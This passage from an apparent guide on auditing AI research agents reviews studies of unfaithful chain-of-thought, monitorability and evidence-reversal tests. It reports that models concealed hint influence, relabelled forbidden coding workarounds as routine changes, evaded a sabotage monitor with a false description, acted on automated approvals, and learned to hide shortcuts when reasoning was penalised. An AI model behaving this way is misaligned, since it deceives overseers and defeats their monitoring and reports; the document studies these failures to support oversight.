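*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarises the earlier results. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues found that cues such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert could sway models without appearing in their reasoning. Also in 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it, and found that the effect on the answer varied widely between tasks. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's 39%.

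Young then gave the same six kinds of hint to 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on 498 multiple-choice questions. The rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Young reports that a model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did. The effects of family, training method and size are hard to separate, though, because the 12 models came from nine families and most families had only one model in the test.

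A keyword search also found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that models recognise the hint's influence and suppress mention of it in the answer. The gap may instead arise because final answers are shorter and have less room to mention the hint. Either way, a laboratory that keeps only the agent's final report will lose most of these acknowledgements.

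The headline rates depend heavily on how a study decides whether a text "acknowledges" a hint. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 influenced answers. The first searched for set phrases such as "the professor suggested". The second ran the same search, then had three language models vote on the texts where it found nothing. The third used only Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether the hint served as a reason for the answer or was just mentioned in passing.

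| Model | Phrase search | Search plus panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 94.4% | 97.6% | 89.9% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 66.5% | 71.9% | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.6% | 94.8% | 74.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 97.5% | 98.9% | 68.3% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 26.5% | 37.1% | 39.7% |
| All 12 models | 74.4% | 82.6% | 69.7% |

The range of 39.7% to 89.9% comes from the Claude judge. With the panel it would have been 37.1% to 98.9%, and Qwen3.5-27B would have ranked first instead of seventh.

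The classifiers disagreed most about sycophancy hints, in which someone suggests an answer. The panel method classified 97.3% of those cases as faithful, and the Claude judge 53.9%. The two agreed on 56.5% of cases, but classifiers with those rates would agree on about 53.7% by chance. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is therefore 0.06, where 1 is perfect agreement.

Much of this is a disagreement about what to measure. Reasoning that reads "The professor suggests A. Iron has strong bonds, so A" mentions the hint but contains no statement that the answer relied on it. Young does not claim that any of the classifiers is correct. A group choosing between two agents should therefore ignore published faithfulness rates unless the same classifier produced both, and even then a different classifier might reverse the ranking. The rates also come from exam questions with a planted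 hint, whereas many things could influence an agent that has worked for hours on a real dataset, and nobody has a list of them.

### Five conditions for relying on the text

Written reasoning has to be more than faithful to be useful for oversight. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) sets out five conditions in sequence, and a failure in any of them undermines those that follow. The framework was written for AI developers who watch for dangerous behaviour, but a laboratory looking for bad research practice depends on the same conditions.

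**The reasoning exists, and the model needs it.** A model does some computation before it writes each token, so it can make a simple decision without writing anything down. Some experimental designs allow much more of this hidden computation. Developers can test whether a model needs its written reasoning by preventing it from writing any and measuring how much worse it does. Davies and Bearman also want qualified outsiders to see the raw reasoning and the relevant details of the model's design. In the catalyst group's work, hard steps are more likely to meet this condition than easy ones. An agent that derives a rate equation over two pages probably needs those pages, but it may need no written reasoning to drop nine rows from a table that already lists them as unusual.

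An agent's written reasoning can drift from ordinary language into a private shorthand that is hard for people to read. When OpenAI reported on a case of misbehaving agents, it printed "plain-language interpretations" beside the original reasoning. Davies and Bearman propose a legibility score from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow), which measures only how easily a person can follow the text. A language model assigns the score after being calibrated against human ratings.

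Davies and Bearman describe three ways a model's written reasoning can be unfaithful, each of which needs its own test. The model may settle on an answer and then produce a justification, which hint tests can detect. It may need the extra computation that comes with writing more tokens, while the words do not reflect that computation. Testers look for this by cutting or altering the reasoning and seeing whether the answer changes as it should. Or the model may use steganography, encoding information in its choice of words. If it does worse after its reasoning is paraphrased without changing the meaning, the exact wording carried information that a reader could not see. A model that passes a hint test could still fail either of the other tests.

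**A monitor can use the agent's written reasoning to catch harm.** The monitor may be a person or another model, and its performance is measured by the share of harmful actions it misses. It can miss them because it is too weak or because it accepts a plausible rationalisation, much as the chemist might accept the agent's label "measurement errors".

**The reasoning adds to what the actions show.** Developers measure how much it adds by comparing monitors that see only the actions, only the reasoning, or both. The chemist doesn't need the reasoning to find out that nine rows are missing. But it could help explain why the agent trained model 2 with poor settings, since the commands would look much the same whether the agent was careless or trying to make model 3 look good.

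### Where frontier models stand

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". Monitorability means how well a monitor can work out from the reasoning what the model did. Most of the decline came from shorter reasoning. Astra more often wrote little or no reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and much of the gap closed when OpenAI compared reasoning of similar length.

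Astra's written reasoning was an unreliable account of its behaviour in two sets of tests. In the first, an opinion planted in health questions shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave a rationale that seemed independent of that opinion. In the second, which used impossible coding tasks, Astra often described a forbidden workaround as normal reorganisation of the code, while GPT-5.6 Sol wrote more explicitly that it was bypassing the rule. OpenAI does not treat this as proof of deliberate concealment. Similar euphemisms, such as "cleaning the data", are common in research.

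Astra is also much better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning when instructed. OpenAI tested this by asking questions with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to avoid certain words. In reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied 60.9% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol managed this in 16.1% of cases, and the older GPT-5.5 Thinking in only 1.7%. In one example, the instruction was to think about anything except the question. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, then answered correctly.

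The example used a trivia question that needed no working. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide reasoning inside unrelated text when a task required that reasoning, so the danger is mostly confined to tasks the model can do without written reasoning. But Astra can do far more without it than earlier models could, and tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggest that the length of task it can manage this way may have grown about tenfold.

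OpenAI also instructed Astra to sabotage a copy of its systems and hide the sabotage. Monitors with access to the model's actions caught far more of it than monitors with access only to its reasoning, and Astra almost never evaded a monitor built for the test that had access to everything. In one of the exceptions, Astra sent requests to an unmonitored copy of a model while doing genuine benchmark work, and described the change as a narrow, permitted test. The monitor had access to both the actions and the reasoning but accepted the description.

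These results mostly come from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI released Astra because, in other tests, it was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to respect security and safety restrictions. Even so, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concludes that developers need other auditing methods in addition to reading the model's reasoning.

According to Davies and Bearman, Anthropic has raised similar concerns, especially about its most powerful models, the Mythos class. When testers used the most effective prompt, Claude Mythos 5.1 had slightly more control over its reasoning than an earlier version. Anthropic's automated audits also consistently find some unfaithful reasoning, though less in the more powerful models.

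Google DeepMind gave a more reassuring assessment of Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026. It called the model harder to monitor than its predecessors, but described its reasoning as "legible, informative, and free of spontaneous obfuscation". It also found that Argon had no more control over its reasoning than Gemini 3.1 Pro did at the same length. That comparison offers little reassurance. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher on this kind of control than any current model, and that nobody knew this when Google released it because the test did not yet exist.

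A laboratory can't yet use such reports to pick the model with the most trustworthy reasoning. Davies and Bearman found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each fully disclose results for only one of the five conditions, the value that reasoning adds to actions. None publishes a full set of faithfulness tests, and their methods differ too much for a direct comparison.

### Google's training accident

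Training can unintentionally make a model's written reasoning less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Taking a shortcut, also known as reward hacking, means getting a high score without doing the task properly. The model could reduce the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing about them less.

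The model learned to write about its shortcuts less. According to figures Cheng quotes from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning during training, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 at the start of training there were 126 at the end. The number the model didn't mention grew from 11 to about 46, while the number it did mention fell only from 89 to about 80. Someone who tracked the model's honesty by counting suspicious words would have seen an improvement while its behaviour got worse.

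This was a small run that did not lead to a production model. But in a comparable Google run where the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at roughly the same rate, so the penalty is the likely cause. Google cites the accident as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning.

A research group that fine-tunes its own agent could easily repeat the mistake. Suppose the catalyst group collects 500 audited runs and trains the agent to avoid whatever the auditors disliked. If the auditors marked down runs because the reasoning mentioned deleting awkward data, the agent may learn to delete the data without mentioning it. The group should grade the actions and results, and hide the reasoning from the grader.

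Even if developers avoid this mistake, the reasoning may not be informative. Astra's control over its reasoning grew during training, although OpenAI is fairly confident that training put no significant direct pressure on the reasoning. OpenAI is still looking for the cause.

### Summaries and missing reasoning

Much of this evidence comes from people who could read the model's raw reasoning, but outside users often receive only a summary of it, or nothing. Davies and Bearman give two legitimate reasons for withholding the raw text: competitors could use it to train their own models, and it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. They therefore recommend access only for qualified outsiders, such as accredited researchers, governments and independent evaluators.

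Even specialist evaluators don't always get access to a model's raw reasoning. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, could see Astra's reasoning on two of its three days of testing. It could not see GPT-5.6 Sol's, so it used an older model when comparing how often models wrote that they were being tested. Google DeepMind says it may share raw reasoning with outside testers when a specific safety question justifies it, and several developers shared their models' raw reasoning with METR under agreed terms. A chemistry group with an ordinary account should expect less access than any of these testers.

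A summary adds another step between the cause of an action and the auditor. It keeps only what seemed important, so it can easily omit a passing remark about prediction errors from a paragraph about data cleaning. The auditor then can't tell whether the summary omitted the remark or the model never wrote it. The summary may also make confused or illegible reasoning look orderly.

The audit trail should label every piece of reasoning as raw, summarised, encrypted or absent. In the invented log of the catalyst run, the quoted sentence about measurement errors appears under "Model's output" without a label. If it came from a summary, the model may never have written those words. The form in which a provider returns reasoning can vary with the model, the product and the account settings, so the group should check the documentation for the exact model version before the run and save a copy of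 that documentation with the trace. An empty field with no explanation could mean that the model wrote no reasoning, that the provider withheld it or that the harness failed to save it.

A group that needs the raw reasoning text can run an open-weight model and save all of it, though the agent may be less capable. Full access would not settle whether the text is faithful, because the rates Young measured are for models of this kind. Asking a closed model to explain each action in its ordinary output is easier, but that explanation is written for the reader, and Young found the fewest acknowledgements in final answers.

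### What unfaithful reasoning is still good for

Some researchers reply that an agent's written reasoning can be useful without being faithful. As Young recounts, Baker and colleagues argued in 2025 that a monitor needs the text to correlate with the behaviour it is meant to detect, which is a much weaker requirement than a complete account of the computation.

In OpenAI's tests where nobody told the model to hide anything, monitors that could read the model's reasoning did substantially better than monitors that could see only its actions. OpenAI has also said that a monitor that reads reasoning would probably have caught the agents involved in the hacking incident that METR investigated, if it had been running.

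In the UK institute's simulated security exercises, Astra often asked the user for permission to act, and sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages. In some of those cases, its raw reasoning showed that it had recognised the messages as automated. A log of actions would contain a request, a reply and an action, which looks like an approval. An auditor would need the reasoning to learn that the model had not mistaken the reply for a person's consent.

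The argument works much better for what the reasoning contains than for what it leaves out. Suppose there is an even chance that prediction errors led the catalyst agent to delete the nine rows. Suppose also that the reasoning would mention them 70% of the time if they did, close to the overall rate from Young's Claude judge, and never if they didn't. A mention would then show that prediction errors were responsible, but the absence of one would lower the chance only from 50% to 23% (0.15 ÷ 0.65). If the chemist has only a summary that keeps such remarks 60% of the time, finding no mention there would lower the chance only to 37% (0.29 ÷ 0.79).

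An agent's written reasoning is useful for finding problems. An audit agent can scan it for phrases like "this would improve the score" and find the ten steps in 2,000 that a person most needs to review. The auditor can then check each lead against the code and data, and a false one wastes only a few minutes. The reasoning also helps with debugging, because when a model writes that it can't find a file, that is usually true.

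The sceptics are right that a lack of suspicious remarks in an agent's written reasoning is a poor reason to let it work unsupervised. This reason becomes weaker as models do more without writing anything down. The written reasoning also cannot establish why the agent took a particular action. Rerunning the agent with altered inputs gives better evidence, but only about its general tendencies.

The same caution applies to the paper the group eventually writes. "The agent excluded nine catalysts because of measurement error" asserts a cause that nobody has tested. The audit trail can support the statement "The agent excluded nine catalysts and recorded measurement error as the reason."

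## Testing whether a conclusion followed from the evidence

Suppose the catalyst report justifies its shortlist with the claim that nickel makes these catalysts more active. The trace contains a calculation relating activity to nickel content and, a few steps later, the sentence about nickel. A checker can confirm that the numbers match their source. But the model was also trained on a great deal of published chemistry, and it might have written the same sentence whatever the calculation had shown.

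*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) ranks the evidence that a model reasoned its way to an answer. Correct answers alone are the weakest evidence. An untested reasoning trace is slightly stronger, and a trace whose steps someone has checked is stronger still. Even a trace with valid steps may have played no part in producing the answer.

### Graphs of an agent's reasoning

One approach is to map how the steps in a trace relate to each other and look for missing connections. Ríos-García and colleagues ran GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B more than 25,000 times on tasks in eight scientific domains. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label the steps in 626 of the traces as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgements about the evidence, updates to a hypothesis or commitments to an answer. It also linked steps with relations such as "this test addresses that hypothesis" or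 "this judgement contradicts that hypothesis".

In one trace, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to identify a compound from its spectra. One of these was a proton NMR spectrum, in which the size of each signal shows how many hydrogen atoms produce it.

| What happened | Label | Link |
|---|---|---|
| The agent proposed an isopropyl ester | Hypothesis | |
| It simulated the spectrum of that ester | Test | Addresses the hypothesis |
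| The simulation had six hydrogens in a signal where the measured spectrum had three | Evidence | Result of the test |
| The agent wrote "So this isn't isopropyl ester" | Judgement | Contradicts the hypothesis |
| It wrote that simulations can have errors, and submitted the isopropyl ester | Commitment | No link to any revised hypothesis |

The agent's excuse was poor. Simulation errors could shift a signal's position, but the six hydrogens follow directly from the structure the agent had proposed. Someone who read only the final answer would not know that the agent had already refuted it.

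Across the labelled traces, such gaps were common:

| Pattern | Share of traces |
|---|---|
| The agent never updated a belief | 71% |
| It ignored evidence it had gathered | 68% |
| It made a claim that it never tested | 53% |
| It revised a belief because evidence refuted it | 26% |
| It tested one hypothesis in several independent ways | 7% |

A trace counts as ignoring evidence if it contains a single unused result, so the 68% is the share of traces with at least one unused result, not the share of evidence that agents ignored. Claude Sonnet 4.5 performed better on the tasks than GPT-OSS-120B but had a higher rate (81% compared with 35%), probably in part because it made more tool calls and so had more results to leave unused. A trace may also show no revision because the agent's first hypothesis was correct.

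The labelling could also have inflated the rates, because the labelling model was instructed to omit uncertain links, and each omitted link can make evidence look ignored. Experts who reviewed 25 traces agreed with 95.7% of the labels and links, but they appear to have judged mainly what the model had marked, so their review reveals little about what it missed. The paper's appendix also lists Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of refutation-driven revision as 41% in one place and 4% in another.

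All three models are well behind current models, so the percentages may not describe an agent a laboratory would use today. Traces still reveal differences that success rates don't show. In *OpenDiscoveryTrace*, Bansal and Balaji (2026) found that three newer models succeeded on 84–89% of scientific tasks, but that Claude Opus 4.6 made 2.5 errors per run and GPT-5.4 only 0.08, as judged by a language model.

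A harness can make the missing steps between evidence and conclusion explicit by requiring the agent to record its beliefs. In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026) had GPT-5.5 give each hypothesis a probability, which it could change only by attaching evidence that passed a check. The agent could call a hypothesis supported at 0.8 or above and refuted at 0.2 or below. In one case, it proposed a hypothesis at 0.35, attached evidence that lowered the probability to 0.16, and marked the hypothesis refuted. An ordinary planning agent with the same model and tools spent 83% of its classified steps on tests and none on explicit belief updates.

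This gives an auditor a much clearer record, but the probabilities are still text that the model wrote. No hypothesis that started with a probability above 0.7 was overturned. As Takahara and Mizoguchi note, the agent may have been confident only when confidence was justified, or it may not have tested its favourite hypotheses hard enough. An auditor can't tell from the record which explanation is right.

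### Withdrawing or reversing the evidence

A stronger test is to change the evidence, run the agent again and see whether its conclusion changes. Zhang and Li (2026) prove in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* that no check of a single run can replace this test, because two agents can leave identical traces on the original data even if only one would change its answer when someone reverses the data. Their argument resembles Zhao's about missing log entries.

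Zhang and Li tested agents on 18 multiple-choice questions about gene activity in single cells. For each question, they made one copy of the data without the key evidence and another in which the evidence pointed to a different answer. They also made a neutral copy, with the rows reordered and identifiers renamed, to check whether editing a file changed answers by itself. It did not, as agents gave the same answer in 98% of cases, the same rate as when they repeated a run.

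One question was which of four genes identifies endothelial cells (the cells that line blood vessels) in human tendon. All 16 runs on the original data gave the correct answer, PECAM1. Zhang and Li then deleted PECAM1 from one copy of the data and swapped its values with those of PAX7, a muscle-related gene, in another.

| Agent | Runs | Answer with PECAM1 deleted | Answer with values swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
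| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 | PECAM1, with a statement that the data did not support an answer | PAX7 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 2 | PECAM1 | PAX7 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 1 | PECAM1 | PECAM1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6-Sol, and Biomni (a biomedical agent running Sonnet 5) | 10 | PECAM1 | PECAM1 |

Zhang and Li call an answer evidence-grounded if it is correct on the original data, changes or comes with a warning when the evidence is removed, and follows the evidence when the evidence is reversed. Accuracy on this question is 100%, but only the three Haiku runs meet all these conditions, so evidence-grounded accuracy is 3/16, or 19%.

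Across all 18 questions, the three Claude models were right 95% of the time with the data and 83% of the time without any data. Their evidence-grounded accuracy was 41%. When the key evidence was missing, they said in 35% of runs that the data were insufficient to answer the question, but gave the original answer anyway in 84% of those runs. When the evidence was reversed, they followed it in 61% of runs and kept the original answer in 30%. GPT-5.6-Sol followed the reversed evidence in 65% of runs and GPT-5.6-Terra in 63%.

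Sonnet 5 answered every question correctly but followed reversed evidence least often (52%), while Haiku 4.5, the least accurate agent, followed it most often (72%).

The likely explanation is that what the models already knew competed with what they measured. Zhang and Li replaced the gene names with meaningless codes in ten of the questions and repeated the test with the Claude models:

| | Real gene names | Coded names |
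|---|---|---|
| Correct with the original data | 94% | 91% |
| Correct with no data | 87% | 27% |
| Followed reversed evidence | 58% | 93% |

The agents could therefore analyse the data perfectly well, but often didn't let the analysis decide the answer when they recognised the genes.

Keeping the original answer isn't always a mistake. With PECAM1 deleted from the data, a biologist could still choose it by ruling out the other three genes, and the format required a choice. When Zhang and Li added the option "the provided data are insufficient", the Claude agents chose it in 57% of the runs with missing evidence and never with intact data. A scientist might also distrust a measurement that contradicts well-established biology. But in most of the runs where the agents kept the original answer after a reversal, they never mentioned a conflict, so a reader would have had no reason to look for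 one.

### Explanations that contradict the agent's own results

An agent can reach a result that its data support and still explain it wrongly. Eulig (2026), in *Position*, had agents simulate a light detector buried in ice to determine whether the arrival times of light could distinguish two kinds of particle, muons and electrons. In four of 20 episodes with Claude Opus 4.6 and three of eight with Gemini 2.5 Flash or Pro, the agent reached a result that held up on the data it cited, but defended it with physics that its own data contradicted.

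In episode 19, Eulig gave Claude a false hint that electrons produce a larger share of early light than muons. Claude checked this, found the opposite and rejected the hint. It then chose a different measure, the spread of arrival times, and claimed that a muon's path produces a spread of 10–15 nanoseconds. But at 10 metres, its own table showed almost the same spread for muons (6.73 nanoseconds) and electrons (6.52 nanoseconds). It also dismissed the share of early light as unreliable, although its table showed a higher share for muons at all three distances it tested.

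The agent rejected the false hint, but a few steps later it failed to compare its explanation with its own table. An auditor who saw only the rejection might have concluded that the agent was careful with evidence in general.

Eulig proposes turning the explanation into a prediction and checking it under conditions that the agent did not use to support it. For example, if a muon's long path spreads out the light, muons should have a clearly larger spread at 10 metres too. This check exposed four of the seven faulty explanations. Eulig found the other three by recalculating the result with a measure already known to be sound, which nobody would have for a new discovery. Eulig designed both checks after classifying the episodes, so catching all seven doesn't establish how well the checks would work on new cases. Eulig also classified the episodes alone, and they all used the same simulation.

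### A test that a laboratory can afford

The catalyst group can test the claim about nickel by giving the agent altered copies of the spreadsheet. The chemist first writes down the claim and a simple statistic relevant to it, here the correlation between nickel content and activity, then makes the copies and recalculates the correlation in each to confirm that the edit worked.

| Copy | How to make it | Acceptable response |
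|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Reorder the rows and rename the samples | The original conclusion |
| Shuffled | Deal the activity values out to the catalysts at random | No reliable effect of nickel |
| Reversed | Replace each activity with the highest value plus the lowest value minus the original | Nickel lowers activity, with or without a warning that this is surprising |
| Coded | Replace the names of the elements with letters | The original conclusion, about the letter that stands for nickel |

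Shuffling the activity values is a better way to withdraw the evidence than deleting the nickel column, because it removes the relationship between nickel content and activity. If the column is deleted but the percentages in each composition add up to 100, the agent can still recover the nickel content by subtracting the other percentages from 100.

Other clues to a swap can survive in the files. While developing their test, Zhang and Li found that one agent had detected a swap from an old file name stored inside a compressed file. They therefore passed every file, including the originals, through the same program to remove such traces. The catalyst group should do the same, and start each run in a new folder with no access to the first report or to the agent's memory of it.

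Ten runs on each copy are enough for a first screen. Suppose the group accepts the agent's conclusion only if the agent responds acceptably in at least eight of the ten runs on the reversed copy. An agent that follows reversed evidence 95% of the time would pass 99% of such tests, and one that follows it 61% of the time would pass 18%. Requiring five out of five would take half as many runs, but the better agent would fail nearly a quarter of the time.

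Three or more unacceptable responses on the shuffled or reversed copy should block approval of anything that relies on the claim. The claim may still be true, but the agent's statement is not evidence for it, so the chemist needs to establish the effect of nickel separately, perhaps with a few minutes of ordinary statistics. Three or more changed conclusions on the neutral copy should also block approval, because the conclusion then depends on chance or irrelevant details. Failure on the coded copy alone is a reason to investigate, since an agent may need to know which elements are involved to analyse them properly.

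A group with more at stake can use the fuller test that Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) describe in *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*. They had OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex answer a yes-or-no question about a dataset on a scale from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes). It answered 100 times with the real data and 100 times with every column shuffled. They also made changes that shouldn't affect the answer, such as adding irrelevant columns or telling the agent what the user expected.

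A "yes" has to pass two checks. The average answer on the real data must be reliably above 50, and the answers on real and shuffled data must overlap by less than 0.2, where

*overlap* = ∫ min(*f*<sub>real</sub>(*x*), *f*<sub>shuffled</sub>(*x*)) d*x*

Here *f*<sub>real</sub> and *f*<sub>shuffled</sub> are the distributions of the agent's answers. The overlap is 0 if the two sets of answers are completely separate and 1 if they are identical. On one dataset, the average was 55.8, which passed the first check, but the overlap was 0.28. The agent leaned towards "yes" on the real data without clearly distinguishing them from noise. Of 11 datasets, five passed both checks and five failed both. Rewolinski and colleagues warn that a few runs can give a different result from the full set, so the catalyst group should run more if the result from its ten runs is close to the threshold. The agent's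 stated confidence was a poor guide to how stable its conclusions were, so asking for it won't replace repeated runs.

### What the test costs

If each catalyst run costs $3 in model fees and the chemist spends two hours at $60 an hour making and checking the four copies, forty runs bring the total to $240. If the $3,600 batch has a 20% chance of being worthless, the test pays for itself by catching a third of all worthless batches, not counting those the chemist would catch anyway. Using only the reversed copy might cost $90, including an hour's work, and would need to catch one in eight.

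The group should therefore start with the reversed copy and make the other copies if the result is unclear or the claim is important. It doesn't need to test every sentence. If the chemist would order the same 12 syntheses whether or not nickel explains the shortlist, the group can delay testing the claim about nickel until it wants to publish it.

Having another model read the original trace costs less, but that model can miss that a conclusion did not follow from the evidence. Zhang and Li asked Claude Opus 5.5 to grade runs on reversed data and gave it the original answer key, as is normal in a benchmark. A run that ignored the reversal received the better grade about nine times out of ten. The grader improved considerably when it was told that matching the key was not enough, but Zhang and Li could discover this only because they had the altered copies.

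### Experiments that nobody can rerun

Even when the group can't repeat an experiment, it can usually rerun the analysis. If the robot has made and measured the 12 compositions, the chemist can alter a copy of the measurements and ask the agent to interpret them again. The agent must be disconnected from the robot during the test, because it might otherwise act on the false results. Every altered file also needs a clear label in the audit trail, or somebody may later mistake it for real data.

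Testing an agent with altered data works less well when the agent chooses each measurement based on the last one, because it may choose a measurement that nobody made. In that case, the group can restore a saved state from just before an important decision, change the latest result, and look only at the agent's next choice. A simulator could supply the missing measurements for a longer test, but the result would depend on how well the simulator matched the laboratory.

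Where even that is impossible, the group can test the claim with a new experiment. Following Eulig's method, the agent would write down a prediction before the robot starts, such as "of two catalysts that differ mainly in nickel content, the one with more nickel will be more active". Making the pair would cost $600. If the prediction fails by more than the normal variation between repeat measurements, the group should not use the nickel explanation to justify approving the other syntheses. If it succeeds, the explanation may still be wrong, because a different explanation could lead to the same prediction.

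### Is replication enough?

Human scientists also ignore awkward results and think of reasons for their conclusions afterwards. Nobody tests whether a chemist would have drawn the same conclusion from reversed data. Other scientists judge the published result instead. On this view, a laboratory should judge agents' findings the same way, and it doesn't matter how an agent reached a finding if other people can replicate it.

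The comparison with people is partly fair. Neither Ríos-García and colleagues nor Zhang and Li gave human scientists the same tests, so their results don't establish that agents are worse. For a specific, measurable claim, replication is better evidence than any test of the agent. If two laboratories make composition 7 and both find it highly active, the group can use it even if the agent picked it for a bad reason. Eulig accepts a similar argument for tools used only under the conditions in which they were tested.

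The argument is weaker for general claims. Three of Eulig's agents found a measure that separated the particles well at 10 metres, but the difference disappeared at 25 metres. Repeating the work at 10 metres would have confirmed the result, so replication would have caught the problem only if someone had thought to change the distance. A wrong explanation does little to help people decide which conditions to try.

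Replication also happens after the group has used its reagents, and it requires someone willing to do the work. Rerunning the same agent can't replace it, because the agents in Zhang and Li's study gave the same answer on nearly every repeat, including many answers that did not depend on the data. An agent that relies on prior knowledge will give consistent answers that are usually right about established facts, but it is most likely to be wrong when the data contain something new.

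Replicating an agent's finding is also weak evidence that its next one will be correct, so it does little to justify letting the agent choose catalysts unsupervised. In the two hardest chemistry domains that Ríos-García and colleagues tested, the chance of succeeding on all of four to six attempts at a task was below 5%.

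## Deciding who answers for the work

A paper on the new catalysts will need authors. The agent chose the exclusions, trained the models and wrote most of the draft, while the chemist approved the plan and the syntheses. If another laboratory finds two years later that composition 7 has no catalytic activity, somebody has to explain how the claim came about, correct it and accept the consequences.

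### Why an agent cannot be an author

*The ethics of using artificial intelligence in scientific research* recounts that in the winter of 2022–23, some researchers listed ChatGPT as an author and journals rushed to write policies. Most journals and publishers now prohibit AI authors. In *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock (2026) conclude that this ban still makes sense when an agent does most of the research.

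Their argument rests on three conditions for moral responsibility. Someone is responsible for an action if they caused it, had a duty concerning it, and are a moral agent, which means they can understand a duty and be motivated to act on it. A three-year-old who breaks a plate in a gift shop caused the damage but isn't a moral agent, so the blame goes to the parent who should have been watching. An AI agent can likewise cause an outcome without being a moral agent. Authors have to answer for their data when questioned and consent to publication, and both require a moral agent, so an AI agent cannot be an author.

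Resnik and colleagues admit that philosophers disagree about whether AI systems could have moral understanding, but the conclusion doesn't really depend on settling that. No university can discipline an agent, and an agent has no career or reputation to lose. The provider may have retired the model before the first complaint arrives. An audit agent with the trace could answer many questions about what happened, but it couldn't retract the paper or face any consequences for being wrong.

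The more serious objection is that scientific authorship never required this much. Levy (2024), in *Responsibility is not required for authorship*, agrees that AI systems can't answer for a paper but argues that human authors often don't have to either. In a physics collaboration with hundreds of authors, hardly anyone could defend the whole paper. Levy's options are to drop responsibility as a criterion, to keep it and substantially revise current practice, or to require each author to answer only for their own contribution. The last option fits how large teams work, and it still seems to exclude agents, since an agent can't answer even for its own part. Dropping the criterion is the only option that would clearly allow agents to be authors.

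If the agent did everything and the chemist only read the draft, nobody qualifies as an author under the usual rules. Resnik and colleagues reply that people should contribute more from the start or, failing that, add something afterwards, such as an audit of the data or a repeat of the experiment. An agent's finding needs an audit and a repeat anyway, so this work has a purpose beyond letting somebody sign. A journal could also list a "guarantor" who answers for the paper without claiming to have written it.

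### Three duties and the moral crumple zone

If agents can't answer for research, the scientists who use them must. Resnik and colleagues give those scientists three duties. They must oversee the agent closely, as they would a graduate student who will make mistakes, and disclose what it contributed. They also remain accountable after publication, which includes answering questions, sharing data and code, correcting the paper and responding to allegations of misconduct.

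Neglecting the last duty can have legal consequences. US rules on federally funded health research allow a finding of misconduct against someone who acted recklessly, which the rules define as acting with indifference to a known risk of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. Resnik and colleagues argue that using AI to conduct research without reviewing its output would qualify. They add that such a case would be unprecedented, and that institutions need guidance on how to distinguish recklessness from negligence.

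Resnik and colleagues argue that a scientist should answer for an agent's fraud, even though principal investigators don't usually take the full blame for a student's. Their reason is that a student can be responsible and an agent can't, so if the scientist isn't responsible, nobody is. This shows that some person has to answer for the work, but not that it should be the person who clicked "approve".

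*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, warns that a human operator can take the blame for a system they barely controlled, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Elish compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots lost control. Blaming only the pilots hides how the design of the automation had left them unprepared to take over.

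Research groups can easily create a crumple zone of their own. Suppose the head of the catalyst group has the chemist sign 30 agent reports a week, and a proper audit of each takes two hours. Auditing them all would take 60 hours, but the chemist's other work leaves only 20 hours a week. The chemist can therefore audit ten reports and has to sign the other 20 with little or no checking. If one of those 20 turns out to be wrong, the approval log shows the chemist's name but not the quota.

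*Autonomous artificial intelligence, scientific research, and human values* lists causal control over the outcome as a necessary condition for responsibility. By that test, the chemist answers for the ten audited reports. Most of the responsibility for the others belongs to the head of the group, who could have lowered the quota or hired a second reviewer. The chemist still has some, because signing an unread report misleads anyone who relies on the signature. In many academic groups, the person who signs also chose the agent and set the pace, so they can't claim they lacked control.

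The crumple-zone worry is therefore a reason to divide responsibility rather than abolish it. A signature should cover only what the signer checked (for example, "I traced the accuracy figure and reran the ranking; I did not check the literature review"). Whoever decides how many reports a signer must check, and how much time each one gets, should also sign for that decision.

### What to disclose

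An author can tell readers about an agent in more or less detail. Here is what each option would reveal about the catalyst run:

| Form of disclosure | What readers learn | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
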